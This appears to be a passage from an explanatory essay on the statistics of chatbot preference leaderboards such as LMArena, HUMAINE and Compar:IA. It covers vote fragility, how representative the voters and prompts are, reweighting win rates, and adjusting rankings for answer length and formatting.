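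Voters can also differ in what they mean by "better". Siththaranjan and colleagues studied this with a dataset in which half of the comparisons record which answer was more helpful and half record which was more harmless. They trained one reward model on each half and one on both, then tested all three on pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a chatbot into harmful behaviour. The reward model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher in 52.4% of cases, the one trained on harmlessness in 3.7%, and the one trained on both in 25.1%. The scores of the model trained on both therefore reflect a standard that neither set of instructions had asked the raters to apply.

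Win rates can hide what matters to users even when scores represent those win rates accurately. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two imaginary populations choosing among six models, a to f. In the first, 60% of people rank the models in alphabetical order and 40% rank them in reverse order. In the second, ten equal groups have ten different rankings. Each pair of models has the same win rate in both populations, so the Bradley–Terry ranking is also the same, with a, b and c at the top. Suppose each person tries these three and keeps the one they like best. Everyone in the second population finds their favourite model, but 40% of people in the first are choosing among the three they like least.

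To rule out such cases, Haghtalab and colleagues borrow a condition called local stability from the theory of committee elections. A list of the top k models is locally stable if, for every model outside the list, at most 1/k of users prefer that model to everything on the list. In the divided population, 40% of users prefer f to all of a, b and c. This is above the 33.3% limit for a list of three, so the list is not locally stable.

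To see whether this could happen with realistic rankings, they used votes LMArena released in 2025 to simulate a population with one cluster of users for each of the 20 largest prompt categories. Users' preferences varied around the ranking for their category. When users within a cluster largely agreed, the Bradley–Terry top four and top five both failed the condition. With more variation only the top five failed, and with the most variation neither failed. This shows that a leaderboard could leave out a sizeable group, but not that Arena does. Real users ask about many subjects, so assigning each to one category may exaggerate how divided they are.

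Haghtalab and colleagues propose their own ranking methods, which met the condition throughout the simulation, but the guarantee they can prove is much looser. For a single list of k models, a little over 16/k of the users may still prefer a model outside it, which is no restriction for a list of sixteen or fewer. The methods also require each user to compare more pairs as the list gets longer, and the log that Chen and colleagues analysed contains fewer than four votes per network address. For now, someone choosing a model for a varied group of people would do better to check separately what each part of the group prefers.

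### New versions and their predecessors

When people use a leaderboard to decide whether a new version of a model is worth having, the single score predictably understates the difference between versions. Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B are two sizes of the same Meta model. Their results against the same other models imply that the larger one should win 60.3% of the battles between them. Bakshi and colleagues report that it won 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes. The larger model leads by 105 points based on these direct votes, compared with 73 points based on results against other models.

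To measure the effect across 1.8 million Arena votes, Bakshi and colleagues added a multiplier k to the Bradley–Terry formula, so that the log-odds of A beating B are k times the difference between their scores. They set k to 1 for unrelated models and estimated it at 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes from one generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same laboratory. A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and one of 70% to 76%.

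Choice theorists predicted this pattern in the 1960s. Two recordings of the same symphony differ in only a few details, so most listeners can agree on which is better, whereas a choice between a symphony and a jazz album is largely a matter of taste. In the formula Φ(m/s), similar models have a small standard deviation s, so the same average advantage m produces a higher win rate. A new version that wins 65% of its battles against the old one may therefore be only slightly more satisfying. The pattern could also arise because voters differ in their taste for features that related models share, as Bakshi and colleagues note, and Arena's data can't distinguish between the two causes.

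The estimate for versions of the same model is the least reliable. It falls from 1.37 to 1.19 if each tie counts as half a win for both sides, and related models tie more often than unrelated ones. A smaller set of votes from 2025 gave multipliers of 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17. Together these differ from what Bradley–Terry predicts, but each is uncertain on its own. Correcting for the effect barely changes the order of the leaderboard, so it matters mainly when comparing two related models by subtracting their scores. Direct battles between the two models, where they exist, are better evidence.

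### How many votes first place rests on

All of these averages are estimated from a limited number of votes. For a single pair with a win rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 98/√n percentage points, where n is the number of decisive votes. A hundred votes give a margin of about ten points, and distinguishing a win rate of 51% from 50% takes about 9,600. Bradley–Terry scores need fewer direct votes between two models because they also use votes from each model's comparisons with other models, but closely matched models at the top of a leaderboard are still hard to rank.

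Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, asked how few votes someone would have to delete to change the leader. They used 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena. There were too many possible sets of deletions to test them all, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models' scores, deleted the votes with the largest effect, and fitted the scores again. Deleting two votes, or 0.003% of the total, swapped the top two models, both preview versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.

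Both votes were upsets, in which one of the previews lost to a far weaker model. Upsets move the scores most because a vote has more effect when its result was unlikely. One user had asked how to write installable Python classes, and the other wanted ideas for C++ projects for a student's CV. When Huang and colleagues showed the answers to GPT-5.1, it judged in both cases that a typical user would have preferred the GPT-4 preview. Tamara Broderick, the senior author, suggested in The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* that the voters might have clicked the wrong button or not been paying attention. They might also have preferred the weaker model's answer, which in the Python case was much shorter, as some people like.

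The experiment shows that these votes were not enough to determine which preview was better. The two were nearly tied, and smaller leads are easier to flip. When Huang and colleagues removed the runner-up from the data, changing the leader took 38 deletions, and when they removed the models ranked second to fifth, it took 63. Similarly, in a ranking of NBA teams, deleting 17 of 109,892 games changed the team in first place.

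Huang and colleagues overturned the ranking by deleting the most damaging votes their method could find, which does not show that ordinary chance would often overturn it. When they deleted 1% of the votes at random, around 575 of them, the leader kept its place in 77% of trials. When they deleted 0.1% at random, it kept its place in 97%. Random errors largely cancel out because they fall on both sides, while deletions chosen to hurt one model all count against it.

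The top-ranked model was much harder to displace on MT-bench, a set of 80 questions judged mostly by graduate students. Changing the leader required deleting 92 of the 3,355 votes. Huang and colleagues think expert judges and carefully written questions are the likely reason. But MT-bench compares only six models, and wider gaps between them could explain at least part of the difference.

Confidence intervals reduce this problem but don't remove it. Huang and colleagues also tested a ranking in which models with overlapping intervals share a place, and 29 deletions were enough to change which models shared first. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) studied the same votes with a similar method and changed the leader by deleting five or reversing three. It then applied a stricter test to several datasets,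 in which the lower model had to overtake the higher one by enough that their confidence intervals no longer overlapped. This took 13 times as many changes on average, so the few votes that can reorder two nearly tied models are generally not enough to make the lower one look clearly better.

The Text Arena now has about 160 times as many votes as Huang and colleagues used. If the votes were spread in the same way, reversing a gap of the same size would require deleting a few hundred votes instead of two. More votes narrow the confidence intervals, which don't account for other sources of error, such as a developer testing several variants and publishing only the best.

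In the same article, Broderick said that if first place depends on two or three votes, nobody can assume that the leader will consistently outperform the other models in use. She is right, but a lead as small as Gemini 4 Carbon's over Gemini 4 Argon wouldn't justify that assumption even if it were certain.

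## Checking whose prompts and votes are counted

Arena's users decide whether to visit, what to type and whether to vote, whereas a researcher running an opinion survey chooses the respondents and the questions. The users' choices determine how far claim 2 (first-sight preference in a stated population) can extend beyond the site's own voters. More votes make a win rate a more precise average over its prompt population without making that population more like any other.

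### Who visits, what they type and when they vote

Arena shows two answers at a time, so it appeals more to people who enjoy comparing models, or who want free use of models that cost money elsewhere, than to people content with one chatbot. Chiang and colleagues expected their users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers, and the traffic fits that description: daily votes jumped whenever they added models or updated the leaderboard. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had voted on the site. English accounted for 77% of their conversations and Chinese for 5%, and no other language reached 2%. Those shares are nearly three years old, and the audience is now much larger.

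A comparison site also attracts prompts that people would rarely type elsewhere. In the LMArena votes from April to July 2025, Jung and colleagues found 205 versions of the question "How many 'r's are there in strawberry?", which AI enthusiasts use as a test. They warn that such repetition can distort rankings, but 205 prompts spread over 53 models affect an average of only about eight of each model's roughly 5,100 battles. The large share of programming and software prompts, about 30%, matters far more to the rankings. That share doesn't seem to have shrunk, since votes on software and IT made up about a third of the Text Arena's total in November 2026.

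Many conversations never produce a vote. Google Analytics counted over a million users of the site by March 2024, at least ten times the number who had voted by January. For 2026, Angelopoulos's figures of 700 million conversations and 82 million votes give about one vote for every eight or nine conversations. Neither ratio measures how often people vote when asked, because users aren't normally asked to vote in direct chats with one model.

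If users vote more often on some kinds of prompt than others, the mix of prompts counted changes, much as it does when ties are dropped. For example, if coding and health battles are equally common but users vote in 20% of the coding battles and 5% of the health battles, there will be four coding votes for every health vote. Turnout can also depend on the answers. Suppose that in 40 battles out of 100 one answer is visibly better, and A wins 30 of them. In the other 60, users see little difference and leave without voting, but their votes would have split evenly. The recorded win rate is 75%, although A would have won only 60% if everyone had voted.

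Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a way to limit this second problem. Scale AI, a company that labels data for AI developers, runs a chat app in which users talk to a model of their choice. The app sometimes offers a comparison with a second model, and users accept or skip it before they see either answer. Their decision can still depend on the prompt, but not on the two answers.

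### How ordinary use differs

The largest public study of everyday chatbot use draws on OpenAI's records of ChatGPT. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include several OpenAI employees, used an AI model to classify about 1.1 million messages from May 2024 to June 2025, each from a different conversation. By the end of that period, about 29% of messages sought practical guidance, such as tutoring or a workout plan, while writing and looking up information made up about 24% each. Over the whole period, only 4.2% of messages concerned programming, about a seventh of the share in the LMArena votes. In June 2025, 73% of messages had no apparent connection with paid work.

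ChatGPT's users aren't a cross-section of the public either. Users under 26 sent nearly half of the messages from adults. The age gap has since narrowed, and according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), the share of messages from people over 35 rose in almost every country during the following year. Guidance, writing and information-seeking were still the leading uses, but making and analysing images and other media was growing fastest and had reached 7.8% of messages. A ranking of text answers is little evidence of how well a model handles those requests.

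These records probably understate programming. They cover personal accounts but not business plans, and Chatterji and colleagues suggest that many programmers have moved from the chat window to specialised coding tools. OpenAI also warns that its *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, probably underrepresents business and technical use. Other products attract different users. Chatterji and colleagues cite an estimate that 33% of work-related conversations with Anthropic's Claude concern programming, close to the LMArena share.

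How a study recruits its users also matters. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a ranking run by Prolific, which recruits paid participants for research. Participants in the United States and the United Kingdom chatted about whatever they liked. Information-seeking accounted for 71.5% of the conversations, and health was the most common subject.

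| Users who wrote the prompts | Programming or technical share | Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors to LMArena who voted | About 30% | Jung and colleagues |
| Users of Scale AI's chat app | 12.4% | Scale AI |
| Holders of personal ChatGPT accounts | 4.2% | Chatterji and colleagues |
| Paid participants in HUMAINE | 2.4% | Petrova and colleagues |

Each analysis defined its own categories, and HUMAINE's figure is for "technical assistance", so small differences in the table mean little. But different definitions can't explain the gap between 30% and 4.2%. LMArena's overall win rate therefore describes an unusual population, though a company that sells tools to programmers might find LMArena's mix closer to its own customers than ChatGPT's is.

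### Reweighting a win rate

Someone who knows what their own users ask can adjust the average. They sort the prompts into types and find A's win rate over B within each type. If W_t is the win rate for type t, and q_t is that type's share of the prompts in the target population, then

target win rate = Σ q_t × W_t

where the sum runs over all types. This is the average E[p(u, x)] split up by type, with the target's shares in place of the site's.

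Suppose model A beats model B on 60% of writing prompts and 40% of coding prompts. In an office where 70% of prompts are writing and 30% are coding, A's win rate is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 54%. In a software firm with 20% writing and 80% coding, it is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 40% = 44%. On the Arena scale, A leads B by 28 points in the office and trails by 42 in the firm, though both results come from the same votes. The models are level when exactly half of the prompts are writing, so a buyer only needs to know whether writing makes up more or less than half of their users' prompts.

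Reweighting makes a win rate less precise when a type of prompt is common in the target use but rare in the votes. Suppose A and B have met in 10,000 decisive battles, 400 of them about health. The margin of error on the overall win rate is about one point. For a clinic where half of the prompts concern health, those 400 votes get half of the weight, and the margin grows to about 2.5 points.

The formula also assumes that A's win rate within each type would be the same among the target's own users and prompts. If the true rate there is V_t, the reweighted figure is off by

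Σ q_t × (V_t − W_t)

and no choice of weights based on the site's votes can reveal this error. Suppose the writing prompts on the site are five-eighths fiction, of which A wins 75%, and three-eighths business letters, of which A wins 35%. Together they give the 60% in the example. But the office writes only letters, so its true win rate is 0.7 × 35% + 0.3 × 40% = 36.5%. The formula predicted 54% and picked the wrong model.

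Narrower categories can reveal differences that a single win rate for coding would hide. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B, an older Meta model, on 30 prompts from each of several narrow topics, with another version of GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the prompts about programming games in Python but only 65.0% of those about basic Python. Thirty prompts per topic is a small sample, though, and splitting categories further leaves fewer votes in each.

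Prompt types that are missing altogether are harder to correct for. If a housing charity's clients write in Somali and nobody has voted on Somali prompts, the formula has a weight for Somali but no win rate to multiply it by. The analyst can only borrow a rate from another language and hope that it carries over. Missing groups of users cause the same problem but are harder to notice, because a category may have plenty of votes from people unlike the intended users. A developer and a retired builder who both ask about back pain may prefer different answers, but both prompts count as "health".

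### How rankings change between categories

The mix of prompts matters only as far as win rates differ between types of prompt. Jung and colleagues show that these differences range from slight to large. They sorted the LMArena prompts into 53 categories, ranked the models by win rate in each, and compared each ranking with the overall one using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was above 0.93 for home maintenance, applied engineering, and servers and storage, but 0.76 for simple factual queries, 0.70 for the visible parts of websites, and 0.60 for data processing and analysis.

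None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. MiniMax-M1, from the Chinese company MiniMax, was 19th overall and first in mathematics, where it won 138 battles and lost 30. Chance would produce some odd results across 53 categories and dozens of models, particularly where votes are few. But it probably doesn't explain MiniMax-M1's result, because the model's win rate in mathematics was more than eight standard errors from its rate elsewhere. Some of the smaller shifts could reflect which opponents a model faced, since these win rates are not adjusted for the strength of opponents.

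A firm that wants a model to clean spreadsheets would therefore learn little from the overall ranking, while a home-repair service could use it almost unchanged. Jung and colleagues built a web interface for adjusting the ranking. Users tick the categories they care about, set a weight for each, read sample prompts to check that a category contains what its name suggests, and see the models in a new order. They tested it with ten people who had developed or evaluated AI models. A test like this can show whether specialists can use the interface, but not whether it helps them choose better models.

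### When researchers know who the voters are

HUMAINE is the most detailed test of whether different people prefer different models. Petrova and colleagues paid 23,404 participants £9 an hour. The participants came from 22 groups defined by country, age, ethnicity and political affiliation, with between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons from each group. They compared two unnamed models from a set of 28 over at least three turns, and typically six, before giving a verdict. Paying people to finish the task largely removes self-selection into voting, and the longer conversations give participants more to judge than a typical Arena battle does.

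The statistical model gives each AI model a general score, then adds separate adjustments for the voter's age, ethnicity and politics. To estimate what the public would prefer, Petrova and colleagues average these adjustments, weighting each group by its census share. This applies the reweighting idea to people instead of prompts, and to scores instead of win rates. Because the adjustments are added independently, the method would miss a preference that older Hispanic voters have but older voters and Hispanic voters in general do not.

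Rankings varied most by age. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age, but among people aged 55 and over it ranked fifth in the United States and tenth in the United Kingdom. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first among older people in both countries. Older participants also chose ties somewhat more often, in 12.5% of comparisons against 9.7% for the youngest group.

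Some of this movement would occur by chance, since many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate. The averages count moves up and down alike, so random errors increase them instead of cancelling out. The contrast between age and the other two divisions is therefore more convincing than the figure of 2.8 places. Participants chose their own subjects, however, so the contrast doesn't show that older people have different tastes. A model may do worse among them because they ask about different things.

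Prolific has a commercial interest in the conclusion that recruited samples matter, but it has released the data for others to check. The participants are still people who sign up for paid online studies, and the census weights ignore education, income and gender. Models are also hard to rank separately for small groups. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) describes a later release with 174,000 votes on 33 models. Even for a shortlist of 15 models, one ethnic group cast only 1,392 votes, or about 13 for each pair. Weighting the groups by population still pools them into one score, which can hide a minority's strong objection to the winner.

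Scale AI advertises "representative rankings" from SEAL Showdown, which is based on comparisons in its chat app. The company verifies each user's country, education, profession, language and age, and lets readers filter results by group. Its users come from over 100 countries, with 32.3% in Asia, 25.0% in North America and 20.4% in Europe. But 88.6% have a college degree, their median age is 31, and only 7.4% are 55 or older. The rankings represent Scale's contributors. According to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025), these contributors take part unpaid because they get free access to expensive models. Arena attracts its visitors with a similar offer of free access.

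Knowing voters' ages helps only if enough older people vote. In an early 2026 version of the ranking, Scale AI listed 8,508 votes for GPT-5.2 Chat, which shared first place. If people aged 55 and over cast 7.4% of them, the estimate of their preference for the model is based on about 630 votes, with a margin of error of roughly four percentage points either way. This is precise enough to detect a strong dislike, but not to rank the leading models for older users.

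Data from PRISM, an earlier academic project, suggest that voters differ in ways that recording their age or country doesn't capture. Its researchers surveyed 1,500 English-speaking online workers in 75 countries, including census-representative samples from the United Kingdom and the United States. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed what participants wrote when asked how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common wish, at 49%, while most other values came up in fewer than a quarter of the answers. Participants also meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views included.

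Two people of the same age and nationality could therefore both ask for the truth and vote for opposite answers. The survey recorded wishes that participants wrote down quickly, and these may not match how they would vote. Sorting the survey answers also took some judgement, and two human coders agreed only moderately. Still, the disagreements among participants make it risky to assume that a sample with the right ages and nationalities also has the right mix of preferences.

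### The operators' reply

Chiang and colleagues argue that open voting has advantages over a small, carefully chosen sample. New prompts arrive every day, whereas the questions in a fixed test can leak into training data. The prompts are also varied. The researchers grouped them by topic and found 600 clusters, the largest of which held only 1% of the total. They conclude that the site collects prompts "accurately reflecting real-world LLM applications", but concede that the mix may be skewed.

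The concession is the sounder statement, because variety shows only that many kinds of prompt are present, not that they appear in the right proportions. A set of prompts could cover every subject while a third of them were about computing.

The number of votes is a better argument, because it makes it possible to correct for the mix of prompts. A topic with 1% of the prompts would have about 92,000 of the 9.2 million votes, close to four times the number of participants in the HUMAINE paper. Arena already ranks models separately on some topics, so a buyer can roughly combine the rankings closest to their own use. But the votes can't be split by traits that Arena doesn't know about its visitors, such as age or profession.

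Operators could also defend the excess of programming prompts by arguing that hard questions reveal differences between models. In the comparison of GPT-4 with Llama 2, GPT-4 won only 53.3% of the prompts about film recommendations. If ordinary requests mostly produce near-ties, a site needs far fewer votes to rank models on difficult ones. This is a good reason to collect difficult prompts, but the resulting lead may be much larger than the difference most people would notice. Someone who mainly wants film recommendations might be just as happy with a cheaper model.

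The panel results also partly support the operators. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Hassabis presented as LMArena's leader in May 2025, came first in HUMAINE too, where Petrova and colleagues estimated a 95.6% probability that it was the best-liked model. In the first edition of Showdown, in September 2025, it ranked first before style adjustment and fourth after it. The three rankings covered different lists of models at different times, so the comparison is rough. But the model's popularity evidently extended well beyond hobbyists, and in Showdown, adjusting for length, formatting and loading time affected its rank more than the change of audience did. Magistral Medium's drop among older people shows that other models' results may carry over less well to different audiences.

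### Questions to ask before applying a ranking

Suppose the housing charity wants to choose a model for its advisers and their clients. It could work through these questions:

- What do our users ask? A random sample of 200 past requests, sorted by type, gives each share to within about seven points.
- Does the ranking have a separate result for each common type, and do the sample prompts in that category look like ours?
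- How many votes compare the models we are considering on those types, and how wide is the margin after reweighting?
- Would the order change under any mix we consider plausible? If A is ahead in every type that matters, the exact shares are unimportant.
- Which of our users are missing from the votes? Language, age and familiarity with chatbots are sensible places to start.
- How often do people see two answers and leave without voting, and does the operator publish that figure by type of prompt?

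If the charity can't answer the questions about missing users or prompts, it can collect votes of its own. If it drew 100 requests at random from its files and had the people who sent them judge the models' answers, the margin of error would be about ten points. A sample that size couldn't separate two closely matched models, but it could show that a model with a 60% win rate on Arena wins only 35% of the time among the charity's clients.

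## Checking what a voter can judge at first sight

If the housing charity collects its own votes, it will have the right voters and prompts. But those voters will still choose between two letters before sending either one, so their votes can reflect only what they notice when reading the letters.

### Search, experience and credence qualities

Economists sort the qualities of a product by when a buyer can judge them. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search qualities, which a shopper can inspect before buying, from experience qualities, which a shopper learns only through use. The cut of a dress is a search quality, and the taste of a brand of tinned tuna is an experience quality. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence qualities, which are hard to verify even after use. One of their examples was appendix removal. The patient feels the same afterwards whether or not the appendix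 was diseased, so they can't tell whether the operation was necessary.

A chatbot's answer has qualities of all three kinds.

| Kind of quality | In the letter about the parking fine | In other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Length, layout, tone, whether it makes the points the user raised | A refusal, the wrong language, a mistake the user already knows to be one |
| Experience | How much rewriting it needs, whether the council accepts the appeal | Whether the code runs, whether the recipe works |
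| Credence | Whether the other letter would have done better | Whether medical advice was right for an illness that would have passed anyway |

Search qualities can affect a vote cast within a minute or two. An experience quality can do so only if the voter can try the answer just as quickly, as when a programmer runs a ten-line script before voting. Otherwise, experience and credence qualities affect the vote only through visible features that the voter takes as signs of them, such as a cited regulation, a confident tone or a full explanation. The vote then measures the hidden quality only as reliably as the sign does, and a factual error the voter misses doesn't count against the answer.

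The same property can be a search quality for one reader and a credence quality for another. A solicitor sees at once that the letter cites the wrong regulation, while the driver may find out only when the council replies, or may never find out.

Even search qualities take time to judge. In the French data that Zilinskas and colleagues analysed, the median answer was 691 tokens (the word fragments that models process). Two answers of that length total roughly 900 words, which take nearly four minutes to read at an ordinary pace. Someone who votes after one minute has skimmed them, and skimmers see headings and bold text first.

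Arena asks visitors to decide "which answer best fits your needs", but when they vote they can only predict that. Users see the models' names once they have voted, so someone who gets a recipe on Monday and learns on Thursday that it fails can't cast a new vote that counts in that battle. Shoppers who dislike one brand of tuna can buy another next time, so their experience eventually affects sales.

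### How style adjustment works

Length and layout are the easiest to count of the qualities a voter can judge at first sight, and several leaderboards adjust for them. *Does style matter?* (2024), by the research group LMSYS, introduced the method on Chatbot Arena, which LMSYS ran at the time. The calculation has four steps.

1. For each answer, count the tokens, headings, bold passages and list items.
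2. For each of these features, divide the difference between the two answers by their sum, (f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B). Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02 on this measure, and answers of 40 and 20 tokens by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases.
3. Rescale each result so that one unit equals one standard deviation across all battles. Call the rescaled difference z_f.
4. Fit the Bradley–Terry model with the style differences added:

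P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β_A − β_B + Σ γ_f × z_f)))

Here β_A and β_B are the models' scores before conversion to Arena points, and γ_f is the style coefficient for feature f. The program estimates the scores and the coefficients together from the same votes. It can separate them because a model's answers vary in length from one prompt to the next. If A beats B more often on the prompts where A's answer is unusually long, the coefficient for length is positive.

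In August 2024 the coefficient for length was 0.249, so an answer one standard deviation longer had 28% higher odds of winning (e^0.249 = 1.28). Between two equal models, that is a win rate of 56%, or 43 points on the Arena scale. The coefficients for lists, headings and bold text were 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019, or three to five points each.

Suppose A beats B in 60% of battles, which gives it a lead of 70 points. Suppose also that A's answers are always one standard deviation longer than B's but otherwise formatted the same. The adjustment attributes 43 of those points to length. A keeps a lead of 27 points, so we would expect it to win 54% of battles if the answers were equally long.

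Each coefficient depends on which other features are in the fit. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111 and the one for bold text from 0.019 to 0.056. Long answers tend to contain more lists and bold text, so when length is left out, their coefficients include some of the effect of length.

### Style adjustment on Arena since 2024

LMSYS wanted to know why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and the Claude models so low, when people's experience with them suggested otherwise. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th place to 11th, and xAI's Grok-2 mini fell from 6th to 18th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

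Adjusting for length alone would have moved Claude 3 Opus only to 14th, while adjusting for formatting alone would have moved it to 8th. Length had by far the larger coefficient, but a model's change in rank also depends on how much its responses differ in length and formatting from other models' responses.

As of 2026, Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without the adjustment. According to the tracking site LLM Reference, the adjusted version was the Text Arena's default view on 28 October 2026. For its search leaderboard, however, Arena made the unadjusted Bradley–Terry fit the default in August 2025, because style seemed to affect votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat.

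LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji and sentiment to the list of features, with sentiment graded from very negative to very positive. Scale AI's Showdown and Compar:IA both adjust for length and formatting, and Compar:IA does so by default.

### What goes with winning in the French votes

In September 2026 Zilinskas and colleagues published an analysis of 137,293 decisive votes on French-language conversations in Compar:IA. They measured only the text on the screen when the user voted. Their main formatting analysis covers 116 models and 137,113 battles. A joint analysis adds length and several measures of language, and covers the same models and the 127,092 battles with complete measurements.

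The table shows how much the odds of winning rise when an answer has one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival. All figures control for which models wrote the answers.

| Feature | Fitted alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
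| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | | | +16.8% |

Between two equal models, a 19.0% rise in the odds raises the win rate from 50% to 54.3%, and an 11.0% rise raises it to 52.6%. The last figure for lists and the middle one for code blocks are too small to distinguish from zero. The estimates shrink from left to right because the features tend to occur together, so none of them shows the effect of adding bold text to an otherwise unchanged answer. They also can't be compared with the 2024 coefficients, because Zilinskas and colleagues standardised the plain difference between two answers, while LMSYS standardised the relative difference.

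Vocabulary variety is the share of distinct words in each stretch of 50 words, averaged over the answer. It had the largest positive estimate in the joint analysis and is almost unrelated to length. Unlike bold text, it is hard to notice without reading. It may partly reflect technical terms that suit the subject, so voters could be responding to precision as well as to good prose.

The joint adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places and Mistral Large 2512 fell 33, while GPT-5.3 rose 43. The changes in rank look larger than the changes in score, since the adjusted and unadjusted scores had a correlation of 0.93. Many models must have similar scores, so a small change can move one past dozens of others. On Compar:IA's website, which uses newer votes and a different adjustment, turning on the adjustment in July 2026 moved GPT-5.3 from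 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium 2508 from 2nd to 28th.

Presentation is much less useful for predicting who wins a single battle. Using a fit that included formatting, Zilinskas and colleagues could identify the winner of 63.5% of the battles. Adding length and language raised this only to 64.2%.

Liu (2026), in a personal blog post, predicted the winners of battles using only eleven features of style and tone, without the models' identities. The battles came from data that LMArena collected between April and July 2025 and described in *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*. Given one battle that a model won and one that it lost, Liu's fit gave the won battle the higher score 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For closely matched models, it did so 58.5% of the time, compared with 53% for a fit that used only the models' strength.

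Liu's conclusion that formatting decides the winner when models are evenly matched is too strong. The 53% for strength is low because Liu picked models with nearly equal win rates, which left little difference in strength to predict from. And the 58.5% for formatting is close enough to guessing that other things must decide most of these battles.

### Whether style is a bias

Suppose a driver asks which documents to send with an appeal. Model A lists five and model B lists three, and most users prefer A's longer answer. They might prefer it because two unnecessary documents make it look thorough, or because the council requires all five and they notice that B left some out. The votes, the length coefficient and the adjusted scores would be the same in both cases. The adjustment therefore removes an undeserved advantage if the extra documents are padding, but penalises A for being complete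 if the council requires them.

LMSYS acknowledged this problem in 2024, giving the example of a worked explanation, which makes the answer to a reasoning question longer and may also make it better. Arena gives a similar warning about sentiment, since positive answers may also tend to be better.

The adjustment for position in Arena's direct-chat battles uses the same mathematics but is easier to justify, because appearing on the left of the screen, unlike length or headings, can't make an answer better.

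Some findings favour treating style as a bias. Scale AI noticed that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often returned unformatted text when called through OpenAI's API, and tended to rank lower. Adjusting for formatting alone raised o3 from 9th place to 5th. Scale AI had chosen not to prompt the models for formatting, so they may have lost some votes because of a setting that a developer could change.

Users also preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users saw the wait as a sign of deeper thought, but adds that something it didn't measure could explain the pattern. Slow models might simply write better answers.

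Other findings suggest that presentation is part of what makes an answer good. In the French data, one standard deviation of extra length raised the odds of winning by 44.6% among shorter answers, but by only 6.3% among longer ones. This could be because short answers often leave out something the user needs and long ones seldom do, but it could also be because voters simply like length, and that preference weakens as answers get longer.

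*Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (Li, Ganti and colleagues, 2025) provides further support. Li and colleagues studied answers to 1,367 maths and logic questions from Chatbot Arena and 80 questions from MT-bench. They scored the explanations on twelve attributes and tested which best predicted people's choices. Completeness, correctness and plausibility were among the best predictors, though AI models did most of the scoring. The paper defines plausibility as sounding right regardless of truth, so voters may reward merely convincing explanations as well as complete ones.

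Formatting can also help people understand a text. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies with 12,201 participants, in which headings, emphasis and similar cues helped learners remember more of the material and apply it better. Putting a deadline in bold is useful if it helps the driver appeal in time. However, the studies tested teaching materials, and a model can put the wrong sentence in bold.

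### Comparison with outside benchmarks

Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with seven measures of capability that don't use votes. If formatting only distracted voters from how capable a model is, removing its influence should bring the ranking closer to these measures. The broadest was the Epoch Capabilities Index, the research institute Epoch AI's summary of many benchmarks, which covered 38 of the models. The unadjusted French ranking had a rank correlation of 0.717 with this index. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation to 0.703, and adjusting for length and language as well lowered it to 0.635.

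On all seven measures, the ranking adjusted for formatting agreed slightly less with the benchmark than the unadjusted ranking did. The joint adjustment did worse than no adjustment on six measures and better on one, the programming test Aider Polyglot, which covered only ten of the models. Every confidence interval for the formatting adjustment included zero, so the differences may be due to chance. The seven results are also not independent, because many of the same models appear in several of them.

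The comparison also omits GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium 2508, which moved furthest among the examples from the live website, because neither has a matching entry in the Epoch index. People's expectations about these two models can't serve as an independent check, because they come from what people have heard about the models and from other evaluations. Many people would expect GPT-5.3 to rank above Mistral Medium, which is why the adjusted order looks more believable.

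These results don't support citing an adjusted rank as better evidence for claim 7 (general capability), but they don't show that adjusting makes a ranking worse. Zilinskas and colleagues also compared their rankings with LMArena's. In that comparison, the formatting adjustment slightly increased agreement, again by amounts that chance could explain.

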